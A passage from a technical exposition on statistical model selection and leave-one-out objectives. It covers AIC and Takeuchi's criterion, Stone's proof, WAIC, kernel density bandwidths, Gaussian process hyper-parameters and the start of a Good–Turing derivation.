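The size of the gap also suggests that an order of 4 is too low. Stone shows that if two nested models are both true and the larger has d superfluous parameters, the larger model's corrected log score minus the smaller's is distributed approximately as ½χ² − d, where χ² is a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. The larger model wins only if χ² exceeds 2d. With 61 superfluous coefficients, the probability of this is less than 1 in 100,000. If Whittle's series is long enough for the approximation to hold, a model of order 4 almost certainly leaves out something predictable. But 65 may not be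 the right order, or even forecast better than, say, 20, because AIC is a noisy estimate and the lowest of many AIC values is low partly by chance. Checking forecasts against later values from the same source would settle the matter, and neither AIC nor the tests can replace that check.

Akaike believed that his criterion removed the subjective choice of a significance level. When a model is chosen by a sequence of hypothesis tests, the result depends on that level, which is usually 5% or 1% by convention, and the chance of error over the whole sequence differs from the level of any single test. His 1974 paper, *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*, presented AIC as free of these ambiguities. The 2 in the formula follows from the derivation, so the user has nothing to set.

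AIC implies a significance level when it compares two nested models. If the larger model has one superfluous parameter, AIC chooses it when the likelihood-ratio χ² statistic exceeds 2, which has a probability of 16%. For ten superfluous parameters, the probability of choosing the larger model is 3%. A likelihood-ratio test at these levels would always agree with AIC. AIC users can't choose the level because Akaike fixed the goal, which is to maximize the expected log score on new data. Someone with another goal has no reason to accept a penalty of 2 per parameter. The 16% does not shrink as data accumulate, so AIC can keep choosing too large a model even when a smaller one is true.

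### Stone's proof

Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same goal and involves no derivation of a penalty. Its total log score is

A = the sum, over i from 1 to n, of log p(yᵢ | θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎),

where θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ is the maximum likelihood estimate without observation i. In 1977 Stone proved that A and Akaike's corrected log-likelihood agree in large samples.

The proof follows what happens to the estimate when one observation leaves. Let sᵢ be the slope of observation i's own log score at θ̂, that is, how fast its score would rise if the parameter increased. At the peak of the total log-likelihood the slopes of all the observations sum to zero. Without observation i, the remaining ones have a total slope of −sᵢ, so θ̂ is no longer their peak. Since the curvature is about nJ, the new peak lies at

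θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ θ̂ − sᵢ/(nJ).

The estimate has moved against the wishes of the missing observation, whose log score falls by the slope times the distance, sᵢ²/(nJ). Adding up these losses over all n observations gives

A ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − I/J,

where I is the average of the squared slopes. With several parameters, I and J become matrices and the loss becomes the trace of IJ⁻¹. If the model is true, a standard identity of likelihood theory says that I = J. The matrix IJ⁻¹ then has p ones on its diagonal, its trace is p, and A equals Akaike's corrected score.

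The agreement is already close in the running example, even with only ten measurements. The straight line's log-likelihood is −3.6, and subtracting 3 for its three parameters gives −6.6. Refitting the line and its scatter ten times, leaving out one point each time, gives a total log score of −6.9.

Akaike's penalty makes AIC approximate the loss that a modeller would observe by withholding each observation in turn, so the penalty is not a separate preference for simple models. AIC also avoids refitting the model n times, which mattered in the 1970s. De Leeuw recalls that cross-validation seemed to involve a lot of dreary computation, whereas maximum likelihood programs could print AIC with no extra work. He nevertheless regards cross-validation as "by far the most natural" justification for the criterion.

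### When the model is false

Stone needed the assumption that the model is true only for the last step, where the trace becomes p. Without it, he could say little more than that the correction lowers the score. Kei Takeuchi had proposed a criterion in 1976, in Japanese, that keeps the trace:

TIC = −2 ℓ(θ̂) + 2 trace(IJ⁻¹).

Dixon and Ward (2018) explain in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a form of Regularization* that the same trace appears in the derivation of AIC if it uses the actual variance of θ̂. The gain on the training data and the loss on new data each become ½ trace(IJ⁻¹).

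The trace can be far from the number of parameters. Suppose the single observation y has a variance of 4, while the model still assumes a variance of 1. The expected value of (y* − y)² is now 8, so the gap in log score is 4, although the model has one parameter. The trace is also 4, because the squared slopes are four times as large as the model implies and the curvature has not changed. The trace also exceeds the number of parameters when a normal distribution, with its mean and variance both estimated, is fitted to data from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. The mean contributes 1 to the trace, and the variance contributes 2.5 because extreme observations strongly affect its estimate, for a total of 3.5 from two parameters.

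AIC's penalty is too small in both cases. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this error because the losses it measures add up to the trace whether or not the model is true. The agreement Stone proved therefore holds for Takeuchi's criterion in general, but for Akaike's only when the model is true.

To compute Takeuchi's trace, the modeller has to estimate two p × p matrices from the data and invert one of them, which adds noise. A simple parameter count is often wrong, but it does not vary from sample to sample. Gelman and colleagues report that statisticians seldom use extensions of AIC like Takeuchi's because they are unstable and difficult to compute.

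### Takeuchi's correction as a training objective

AIC and TIC choose among models after maximum likelihood has estimated each one. They don't change the estimates. A model with too many parameters, none of which the modeller wants to drop, remains overfitted. The usual remedy is a penalty whose strength λ the modeller has to tune. Dixon and Ward tried to do without λ by putting the correction inside the training objective. They maximise

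ℓ(θ) − ⅓ trace(I(θ)J(θ)⁻¹),

with I and J estimated from the training data at each candidate value of θ. If the trace were always p, subtracting it would change nothing. But it varies with θ, so the optimum moves away from the maximum likelihood estimate towards values at which single observations have less pull.

The factor ⅓ comes from a theorem in the paper that is hard to accept, according to which the new estimate has one ninth of the variance of maximum likelihood in large samples. The proof treats the correction as a penalty on the distance between θ and the ideal value θ₀, which would leave the estimate a third as far from θ₀ as the maximum likelihood estimate and so give it a ninth of the variance. But θ₀ is unknown, and the trace in the actual objective contains no information about where it lies. The log-likelihood also grows in proportion to n while the trace does not, so the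 two estimates should behave alike in large samples.

The experiments do not support the theorem either. Dixon and Ward simulated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. On ten such problems with 100,000 training observations each, maximum likelihood's average loss on new data was 0.00031 higher than the true model's. Cutting the variance to a ninth would have reduced this gap to about 0.00003, but their method reduced it only to 0.00022.

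In a larger experiment with 300 repetitions, they compared the method with ridge regression and with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. They chose λ for each by tenfold cross-validation. The table shows the change in loss on new data (minus the average log score) relative to maximum likelihood, in thousandths. Negative numbers are improvements.

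| Inputs | Training observations | Ridge | Lasso | Trace correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 500 | +0.34 | +2.08 | −0.31 |
| 20 | 500 | +0.91 | +5.42 | −1.33 |
| 20 | 5,000 | +4.28 | +4.52 | −0.01 |

The trace correction improved on maximum likelihood in every row, without anyone tuning its strength. With five inputs, ridge did about six times better than the trace correction. With 20 inputs, the trace correction did better than ridge, but its gain of 0.0013 is small compared with typical losses of around 0.5, and with 5,000 observations the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

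The poor results of the standard penalties are also suspect. A λ near zero reproduces maximum likelihood, so with 5,000 observations cross-validation should easily have found a value that did almost no harm. Yet ridge did more harm with 5,000 observations than with 500, which looks more like a problem in the fitting or in the search for λ than a weakness of penalties. The experiments show that a correction derived from prediction can shrink estimates usefully without a tuned strength. But they are weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned penalty, and the constant ⅓ has no sound derivation.

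### A prior that reproduces the penalty

A Bayesian modeller can instead build the correction into the prior. Bayesians often compare models by the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters. The result depends on the prior, which a modeller has to choose even without prior knowledge. In *An objective prior that unifies objective Bayes and information-based inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2015) choose it by predictive performance. Their w-prior weights parameter values so that the log marginal likelihood is an unbiased estimate of the log score on n new observations, whichever parameter value is true.

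For a model with p parameters and a large sample, the w-prior is

w(θ) = √det J(θ) × (n/2π)^(p/2) × e^(−p).

The factor √det J is Harold Jeffreys's prior, which gives the same results however the model is parameterised. When the likelihood is a narrow peak around θ̂, the volume under it is the peak's height times (2π/n)^(p/2)/√det J. Multiplying by the w-prior cancels everything except the height and the prior's factor e^(−p), so the log marginal likelihood is ℓ(θ̂) − p, which is Akaike's corrected score.

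Averaging over models of different sizes with the w-prior shrinks the estimates. Suppose ten observations have a mean of 0.5 and a known standard deviation of 1, and there are two candidate models, one that fixes the true mean at zero and one that estimates it. Estimating the mean raises the log-likelihood by 1.25 but adds a penalty of 1 for the extra parameter, so the larger model gets e^0.25 = 1.28 times the weight of the smaller, or 56% of the total. The averaged estimate of the mean is 0.28. Stone's leave-one-out rule, applied earlier to the same numbers, shrank the mean to 0.29, and neither method required the modeller to set the strength of the shrinkage.

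LaMont and Wiggins conclude that smoothing, hyper-parameters and vague priors are unnecessary once predictive performance sets the weights. If they calibrated the prior to postdictive fit instead, the weight of larger and larger models would grow without limit, and an infinite series of nested models would have no usable prior.

Their mathematical argument covers less than the conclusion suggests. For a model of fixed size, n and p are constants, and the w-prior has the same shape as Jeffreys's prior. In a linear regression with known noise, that prior is flat, so the posterior distribution centres on the maximum likelihood estimates and no coefficient shrinks. Shrinkage comes only from averaging with smaller models, and the modeller still has to choose which ones to include. In the example above, the estimate shrank toward zero because one of the candidate models fixed the mean at zero.

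The w-prior is also not an ordinary probability distribution over parameter values. Its total can be infinite, and it changes with the number of observations because more data allow a finer distinction between neighbouring parameter values. LaMont and Wiggins accept this and treat the w-prior as a weighting of models, not as a statement of belief. An exact formula exists only in special cases, and the agreement with AIC holds only in large samples that satisfy the assumptions of Akaike's derivation.

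### Penalised fits

Many modellers prefer to keep the penalty and set its strength, λ, with an Akaike-type criterion. Plain AIC cannot do this, because the number of parameters is the same for every λ. In 1989, Ritei Shibata extended Takeuchi's criterion to penalised fits by including the penalty in the slopes and curvatures from which the trace is calculated. Modellers can then try many values of λ and keep the one with the lowest score. Dixon and Ward object that this leaves the form of the penalty open, and that a good form may be harder to find than good parameters.

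*A simple data-driven method to optimise the penalty strengths of penalised models* (Thomas and Lipka, 2022) replaces the trace with a simulation. The method suits measurements with known error sizes, which are common in astronomy. It fits the penalised model, adds artificial noise to the fitted curve, and refits the model to the result. A more flexible model follows the artificial noise more closely in the second fit. The sum of the covariances between noise and fit, each divided by the noise variance, gives the effective number of parameters from the previous section. AIC is then the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its error variance, plus twice this number.

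Their test case simulates the light that gas in a galaxy emits around one wavelength, measured at 71 points. The most flexible model has a separate free value at each point and a penalty on the curvature of the resulting line. With no penalty, it passes through every point, so its residuals are zero, its effective number of parameters is 71, and its AIC is 142. The curve behind the simulated data has 11 parameters, and fitting those would leave a residual sum of about 60, for an AIC of about 82. A stronger penalty moves the flexible model's AIC toward that value by lowering its effective number of parameters, until the model becomes too stiff and the residuals grow. The method's weak point is that the artificial data resemble the real data only if the initial fit is already reasonable.

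When physicists' measurements are correlated, a proper fit needs the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, but an estimate from few samples is often close to singular, which makes the fit unstable. A common remedy is to raise the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix. The usual extension of AIC to such fits depends on how much they are raised, so it cannot fairly compare fits to different parts of a data set that need different adjustments. Laudicina (2026), in *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data*, derives a correction that estimates the score under the original matrix.

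Laudicina tested the new criterion on simulations of the strong nuclear force for which the unadjusted fit was still possible and could serve as a benchmark. With one model and one set of points, the usual extension differed from the benchmark AIC by up to 42 units as the adjustment grew, while the new criterion stayed within one unit. A difference of a few units is normally enough to choose between models, so an error of 42 makes the usual extension useless for this purpose. When used to choose which time steps to include in the fit, the new criterion selected the same starting point as the benchmark. The derivation assumes that the model is adequate and that the adjustment removes only poorly measured information. If the adjustment removes information that the parameters depend on, the new criterion may no longer match the benchmark.

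### Small samples and singular models

AIC's correction of one unit per parameter is a large-sample result and can fail badly on small samples, as it does in the running example. The degree-nine polynomial has 11 parameters, including the width of the scatter, and the resulting penalty of 22 cannot offset a log-likelihood that has no upper limit. AIC therefore selects the polynomial, which leave-one-out cross-validation clearly rejected.

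For regression with normal errors, if the model contains the truth, the expected gap between the log scores on the training data and on new data at the same inputs is exactly np/(n − p − 1). For the straight line, which has p = 3, the gap is 5 with ten points. It grows without limit as p approaches n − 1. A modeller with few observations should use this formula in place of p, and many do.

Other models violate the derivation's assumptions at any sample size. If one curve in a mixture of two bell curves has a weight of zero, its centre has no effect on the predictions and can take any value. The log-likelihood then has a flat ridge instead of a peak, J has no inverse, and the estimate does not converge to a single point. Statisticians call such models singular. Neural networks with more units than necessary are singular for the same reason. Counting parameters is of little use for these models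 because some parameters may have no effect on the predictions.

Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, avoids both the peak and the count. It starts from Bayesian predictions, which average over the posterior distribution of the parameters instead of relying on one estimate. The effective number of parameters is

the sum, over i from 1 to n, of the posterior variance of log p(yᵢ | θ),

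and WAIC subtracts it from the log score of the training data. (Many programs multiply the result by −2, as for AIC.) The variance is large for an observation whose log score changes a lot between plausible parameter values. A parameter that affects no prediction adds nothing to it. Watanabe proved that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out agree in large samples, even for singular models, which extends the agreement between AIC and cross-validation to cases that Stone's proof excludes.

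The effective number of parameters can depend on the data as well as the model. Gelman and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution when the prior allows only positive values. If the observations average far above zero, the restriction is irrelevant and the mean counts as one parameter. If they average close to zero, the restriction supplies about half the information and the effective number is about ½.

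In very small samples, WAIC's correction depends on which version of the formula is used. For normal data with variance 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the variance formula gives an effective number of parameters close to 1 when n is large and exactly ½ when n = 1. The ½ is correct because, after one observation, the Bayesian prediction for the next has a variance of 2 instead of 1, which halves the expected gap in log score from 1 to ½. An alternative version, which Gelman and colleagues also examine, gives 0.31 when n = 1 and so corrects too little. They recommend the variance formula, partly because it comes closer to leave-one-out in practice. Leave-one-out can't be computed when n = 1, since removing the only observation leaves a flat prior and no prediction.

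WAIC and leave-one-out also differ in larger samples if the model is very flexible. Like the optimism formula, WAIC estimates how well the model predicts new responses at the old inputs, while leave-one-out estimates how well it predicts at new inputs. Predicting at new inputs is much harder when the model's prediction at one input depends only weakly on the data at others. Leave-one-out is therefore the better score for a model that will be used on new inputs, even if it requires refitting the model.

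## Leave-one-out likelihood as a training objective for density models

A density model describes how observations are distributed. If the model is flexible enough, maximum likelihood fails, because the best-scoring model just reproduces the training data. Training on the leave-one-out score prevents this without a penalty term, so density models are the clearest case for the stronger form of the claim.

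### How maximum likelihood copies the data

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, called a kernel, on every observation and averages the bumps. For observations x₁, ..., xₙ the estimated density at x is

f(x) = (1/n) × the sum, over j from 1 to n, of K(x − xⱼ),

where K is often the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation h. The width h is called the bandwidth. A large h blurs real features of the data, and a small h gives each observation its own spike.

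Maximum likelihood always sets h to zero. The kernel centered on each training point has height 1/(h√(2π)) there, so the model's density at that point is at least 1/(nh√(2π)). This bound grows without limit as h shrinks. At h = 0, the fitted model is a set of infinitely narrow spikes, and samples from it are exact copies of training points.

Other flexible models have the same problem. According to *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), maximum likelihood turns any sufficiently rich model into spikes on the data points. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have a different training objective, but its exact optimum also reproduces the training images unless their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that networks trained on photographs of faces start to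 overfit well before they reproduce training images. The loss on 2,048 held-out images therefore gave early warning of memorization, but it was not part of the training objective.

### Two points, a duplicate and an outlier

Suppose the data are two points a distance d apart. Leave-one-out scores each point using only the kernel on the other, so each has the log score

−½ ln(2π) − ln h − d²/(2h²).

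The second term favours a small bandwidth and the third a large one. Setting the derivative, −1/h + d²/h³, to zero gives h = d. The table shows the total log scores for d = 1.

| Bandwidth | Ordinary log score | Leave-one-out log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.35 | −3.47 |
| 1 | −2.28 | −2.84 |
| 0.5 | −1.58 | −4.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | −97.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.99 | −9,993 |

If the two points coincide, d is zero and the third term vanishes. The leave-one-out score then rises without limit as h shrinks, just as the ordinary likelihood does, because the prediction for each point leaves out that point but includes a spike at the same location from its duplicate.

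In a larger data set with one shared bandwidth, a single pair of duplicates does not cause a collapse. For points at 0, 0 and 1, the best bandwidth is 0.72, because a very narrow kernel would give the point at 1 almost no density. Points at 0, 0, 1 and 1 do cause a collapse, because every point has a duplicate. Rounding can produce such data. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022), which estimates how many galaxies or quasars there are at each brightness and distance, finds that leaving out one observation is not enough because many recorded redshifts are repeated, so it uses a "leave-more-out" estimator.

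Outliers have the opposite effect. Adding a third point at 10 to points at 0 and 1 raises the best shared bandwidth from 1 to 6.9. At a bandwidth of 1, the outlier alone would have a log score of −42, so a larger bandwidth gives a better total score even though it heavily blurs the density over the other two points. If the outlier moves further away, the best bandwidth stays at about 70% of its distance from them.

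This depends heavily on the shape of the kernel. A Cauchy kernel, which has much more probability in its tails than a normal kernel, also gives h = d for two points. But with the third point at 10, its best bandwidth is only 1.8.

### Heavy tails

Habbema, Hermans and van den Broek proposed leave-one-out likelihood for kernel estimates in 1974, as did Duin in 1976. It is now a standard option in statistical software, such as the R package described in *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020).

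The weakness of leave-one-out likelihood with heavy-tailed data became clear in the 1980s. It is easiest to see with a kernel that is zero beyond the bandwidth h. If an observation has no neighbour within h, its leave-one-out density is zero and the total log score is minus infinity. The bandwidth must therefore be at least as large as the largest nearest-neighbour distance in the data, which usually belongs to an observation in a tail.

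The bandwidth must shrink towards zero for the estimate to approach the true density as data accumulate. In samples from an exponential distribution, the gap between the largest and second-largest observations has the same distribution for every sample size, so the bandwidth does not converge to zero. With heavier tails, the gap grows. Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye (1989) proved a general result for kernels of finite range in *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics and Convergence*. Under mild conditions on the tails, the total absolute error of the estimate goes to zero exactly when the sample extremes are stable, meaning that the largest and smallest observations become predictable as the sample grows.

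Normal data pass this test but still give poor results. The gap at the edge of a normal sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n), whereas a good bandwidth shrinks as n^(−1/5). Going from a thousand observations to a million reduces the gap by about 30% and a good bandwidth by about 75%. Broniatowski and colleagues show that the error falls more slowly than any power of n, a rate they call "disastrous to say the least". They advise transforming or truncating the data first unless the data have a bounded range and a density that stays above zero at the edges.

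But their measure of error is not the log score. Under the log score, a wide bandwidth is right if the only available kernel has a finite range, because a narrower one risks an infinite loss. *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation* (Hall, 1987) shows that, under the loss that corresponds to the log score, leave-one-out generally gives a bandwidth of the right order of magnitude, and achieves the lowest possible loss in large samples if the kernel's tails suit the data.

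### One bandwidth per point

A single bandwidth cannot suit both crowded and sparse regions. Bölat, Tindemans and Palensky (2023), in *Stable Training of Probabilistic Models Using the Leave-One-Out Maximum Log-Likelihood Objective*, gave each observation its own bandwidth σⱼ. Their aim was to generate artificial electricity data, for which exact copies of real records are useless and can breach privacy. They ruled out regularisation as an ad hoc limit on the model's flexibility and relied on the leave-one-out objective alone:

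the sum, over i, of log [the sum, over j ≠ i, of the density at xᵢ of the kernel on xⱼ].

They proved three theorems about this model.

Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the log-likelihood becomes infinite exactly when at least one bandwidth goes to zero. If one kernel collapses, its point gets an infinite density while the other kernels still give every other point a positive one. Conversely, if all bandwidths stay above some positive limit, no density can exceed a fixed value. A single collapse stops the optimisation and leaves the other bandwidths at arbitrary values.

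The second states that no bandwidth goes to zero at an optimum of the leave-one-out objective, provided that no two observations are identical. Widening the kernel on xⱼ raises its density at another point xᵢ as long as σⱼ is less than the distance between them divided by √k, where k is the number of features in each observation. If σⱼ is below this limit even for the nearest neighbour, widening the kernel improves the score of every point that it helps to predict. Such a bandwidth can't be optimal. (The lower limit stated in the paper's proof is slightly too high, since it would exclude the correct answer h = d for two points, but the conclusion holds.)

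The third states that the leave-one-out objective cannot become infinite, again assuming no duplicates. If m is the smallest distance between any two observations, the density a kernel gives another point is at most its density at distance m with σ = m/√k. This maximum is finite, so it limits the whole sum.

These theorems rule out exact copying but not near-copying. If two observations almost coincide, m and the lower limit on their bandwidths are both tiny. A single exact duplicate is more harmful here than with a shared bandwidth. With points at 0, 0 and 1, the kernel on the first zero can collapse onto the second, while the kernel on the second stays wide enough to cover the other two points. Bölat and colleagues note that continuous data contain no exact duplicates, but recorded data are always rounded, which can create them.

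### An algorithm in which no point explains itself

Bölat and colleagues also gave each kernel a weight πⱼ and fitted both sets of parameters with a modified expectation-maximisation algorithm. This standard method for mixtures alternates between two steps. The first divides responsibility for each observation among the kernels, in proportion to how much density each contributes there:

rᵢⱼ = πⱼ × (density of kernel j at xᵢ) / (the same product summed over all kernels except i), and rᵢᵢ = 0.

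The second step updates the kernels:

σⱼ² = (1/k) × the average squared distance from xⱼ to the other points, weighted by rᵢⱼ,

πⱼ = the average of rᵢⱼ over all n observations.

The only change from the ordinary algorithm is that rᵢᵢ is set to zero. Otherwise, each point's zero distance to itself would enter the average and pull the bandwidth down. The narrower kernel would then take even more responsibility for its own point, and its bandwidth would keep shrinking towards zero. With the rule, σⱼ is at least the distance to the nearest neighbour divided by √k from the first update on. For two points a distance d apart on a line, the first update gives σ = d.

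They tested the models on two sets of power data. The European set holds the average daily electricity consumption of 15 countries on 2,099 days, and the Danish set has 8,784 hourly records of eight quantities, covering demand and solar and wind generation. They trained on a random 80% of each set and compared each leave-one-out model with a Gaussian mixture that had about the same number of parameters and was fitted by maximum likelihood. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves with adjustable centres, widths and orientations.

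Each model was scored by generating artificial data from it and measuring how much these data differed from held-out data, using two statistics, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and energy distance. The result was then compared with the difference between the real training data and the held-out data. The table shows the gap between the two average differences in thousandths, and a smaller gap is better.

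| Model | Europe, MMD | Europe, energy | Denmark, MMD | Denmark, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, bandwidths only | 5.91 | 23.99 | 1.58 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out, bandwidths and weights | 2.50 | 5.97 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Smaller Gaussian mixture | 4.10 | 14.30 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Larger Gaussian mixture | 1.25 | 3.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Adding weights improved the leave-one-out model on every measure. The larger mixture was still clearly better on the European data, while the ranking on the Danish data depended on the statistic. The shape of the kernels may explain the European result. Consumption in neighbouring countries tends to rise and fall together. A mixture can stretch its bell curves along that pattern, but the leave-one-out kernels are equally wide in all directions.

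The mixtures occasionally collapsed during training, which the leave-one-out models cannot do. That matters for equipment that has to refit a model without supervision. But the tests don't show that leave-one-out training predicts better than maximum likelihood with a well-chosen penalty, because they included no such model and used generated samples instead of held-out log scores for the comparison. The leave-one-out models also have at least one parameter per observation, so milder overfitting is still possible even though the theorems rule out collapse.

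### Gaussian processes

The evidence from regression is more extensive. A Gaussian process models an unknown function by treating its outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal. A covariance function specifies how strongly two outputs are correlated, usually based on the distance between their inputs. Its hyper-parameters include a length scale (the distance over which the correlation fades) and the noise variance.

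Leave-one-out predictions need no refitting. If C is the covariance matrix of the n observed outputs y, including noise, and the prior mean is zero, the prediction for yᵢ from all the others is normal with

mean = yᵢ − [C⁻¹y]ᵢ / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ and variance = 1/[C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This plays the same role as the leverage formula for least squares. Fitting already requires factorising C, which takes on the order of n³ operations. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that the leave-one-out errors then require almost no extra computation. The paper uses them as a check when each data point comes from a computationally demanding calculation and holding any out would be wasteful.

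The usual training objective is the marginal likelihood, which averages over all the functions the model allows. *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* (Williams, 2006) compares it with the leave-one-out score. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of log p(yᵢ | earlier observations, θ), and the leave-one-out score is the sum of log p(yᵢ | all other observations, θ), so neither uses an observation to predict itself. The marginal likelihood includes predictions made from very few observations, which depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The leave-one-out score estimates how well the model predicts from nearly all the data, whether or not those assumptions hold, so it should be more robust if they are wrong.

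*Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (2013) reports that, as expected, cross-validation did better than maximum likelihood when the correlation model was misspecified. Cross-validation helps less when the model is adequate. Williams reports that the two objectives gave similar accuracy on a robot-arm problem with 44,484 training examples and 23 hyper-parameters, and that the marginal likelihood was quicker to optimise.

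Leave-one-out can do worse with little data. In *Predictive Approaches For Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes*, Sundararajan and Keerthi trained models on two problems, predicting the impedance and the phase of simulated electrical circuits. They repeated each experiment 100 times and tested on 5,000 new points. The table shows the average log scores per point.

| Training points | Impedance, marginal likelihood | Impedance, leave-one-out | Phase, marginal likelihood | Phase, leave-one-out |
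|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.24 | −7.29 | −1.05 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −6.71 | −6.65 | −0.82 | −0.86 |
| 200 | −6.49 | −6.44 | −0.68 | −0.70 |

With 50 points, leave-one-out did worse than the other objective on both problems. A prior on the hyper-parameters, which is a form of regularisation, did better than either objective on both. Sundararajan and Keerthi attribute leave-one-out's weakness to noise, since a small sample gives a poor estimate of predictive performance. With more data, leave-one-out did better than the other objective on impedance and nearly as well on phase.

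They also tried minimising squared errors on the left-out points instead. This objective can't determine the noise level, because multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Adding the predicted variance to the squared error is worse, because the best noise level is then always zero. The log score avoids both problems because it penalises predicted variances that are too small or too large.

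Krauth, Bonilla and colleagues (2017) reported the largest gain. In *AutoGP*, they trained Gaussian processes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Training the hyper-parameters on an approximate leave-one-out score gave an error rate of 1.55%, which was 40–45% lower than with the standard objective. Some of this gain may come from replacing a poor approximation, because the marginal likelihood could not be calculated exactly at that size and the standard objective was only a lower bound on it. On a second task, judging whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, the error rate fell only from 24.06% to 24.04%.

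In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) criticise the marginal likelihood for fitting well but generalising poorly when its assumptions fail. Yet they report that, in their experience, the marginal likelihood trains faster and predicts better than leave-one-out. They suspect this is because leave-one-out omits only one point at a time. If inputs lie close together, each omitted point still has near neighbours, so the score mainly tests prediction over short distances.

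Gaussian processes can also collapse, much as in the case of duplicate points. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, consider noiseless data that differ from the prior mean by the same constant everywhere. Maximizing the marginal likelihood then gives an infinite length scale, and the model predicts every new value with complete certainty, even from only two observations. They prove that a form of cross-validation also gives an infinite length scale. Assuming some noise in the data removes the problem, but the fitted curve then no longer passes exactly through the observations.

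### Recent uses and remaining choices

Researchers still train on leave-one-out scores, often with additions that address these weaknesses. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2025) weights each observation's log score so that outliers have less influence on the hyper-parameters. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, Skorna, Gottfried and colleagues (2026) simulate how a small protein fragment interacts with a cell membrane. They combine the leave-one-out likelihood with priors that discourage physically impossible settings, then average over plausible hyper-parameters instead of picking the best ones. Their error estimates followed the true errors across a wide range of conditions.

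Some methods use leave-one-out for only part of the fit. *Kernel Regression for Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Residual Risk* (2026), a study of where school shootings occur in the United States, re-estimates a kernel bandwidth by leave-one-out while fitting the other parameters. The bandwidth typically settles within five or six updates. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) suggests using leave-one-out to find starting values, but then sets the noise level on separate held-out data.

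A leave-one-out score can also reward the wrong kind of prediction. A modeller can check whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate by using kernels to average the outcomes of cases with similar probabilities. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) finds that leave-one-out likelihood selects extremely small bandwidths, which makes the estimated calibration error too high. The likelihood measures how well the kernels predict which probabilities the classifier will output, but the modeller needs to predict how often the classifier is right. Confident classifiers also give many cases almost the same probability, which would reduce the bandwidth further.

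Even where the objective works, the modeller makes several choices by hand. Bölat and colleagues chose normal kernels of equal width in all directions. They rescaled every feature to the same standard deviation, which determines the distances between observations. They started all the bandwidths at 0.1 after a search in which no starting value was best on every score. Users of Gaussian processes choose the form of the covariance function, and often a prior as well.

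A modeller could also use leave-one-out scores to compare some of these choices, such as normal and Cauchy kernels. This works only if every candidate is a proper density measured in the same units. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) applies the method to ways of dividing data into groups, where the user must choose how to measure the distance between two groupings. Its kernel is e^(−γ × distance), and it multiplies the score by γ to imitate the normalising constant of an ordinary density. Without that factor, γ = 0 would always score highest, because it gives every grouping the maximum score of 1.

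## Leave-one-out estimation of word probabilities

Maximum likelihood makes a flexible density model collapse onto its training points. Similarly, it makes a model of words assign zero probability to anything absent from the training text. Leave-one-out training removes these zeros. For word counts, the optimum can be derived by hand, and it is a formula that Alan Turing had found half a century earlier by a different method.

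Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, explains how such a zero affects speech recognition. A recogniser multiplies the probability of a sentence by the probability of the sound given that sentence. If even one word pair in the sentence is missing from the training text, the product is zero, and the recogniser will never transcribe the sentence, however clearly somebody speaks it.

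More text helps only slowly, because most words and word combinations in any language are rare. In an early experiment with 1.5 million words of training text, 23% of the three-word sequences in another 300,000 words had not appeared in the training text.

### Deriving the Good–Turing formula

Let N be the number of words in the training text, and let nᵣ be the number of different vocabulary words that occur exactly r times in it, so n₀ is the number that never occur. Suppose the model gives the same probability, pᵣ, to every word seen r times. Each candidate is then a rule for turning counts into probabilities. Leave-one-out needs such rules because, if it chose among fixed probabilities, it would pick the maximum likelihood estimate again.

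Now leave out one occurrence of a word seen r times. The remaining text contains the word r − 1 times, so the model predicts the missing occurrence with probability pᵣ₋₁. The text has r × nᵣ occurrences of this kind, and the leave-one-out log-likelihood is

the sum, over r from 1 upwards, of r nᵣ log pᵣ₋₁.

The probabilities of all the words must add up to one, so the sum of nᵣpᵣ over r from 0 upwards is 1. A weighted sum of logarithms of shares is highest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The words seen r − 1 times have a total share of nᵣ₋₁pᵣ₋₁ and a weight of r nᵣ, and the weights add up to N. The best share is therefore r nᵣ/N. Dividing it equally among the nᵣ₋₁ words and renumbering gives

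pᵣ = (r + 1) nᵣ₊₁ / (N nᵣ).

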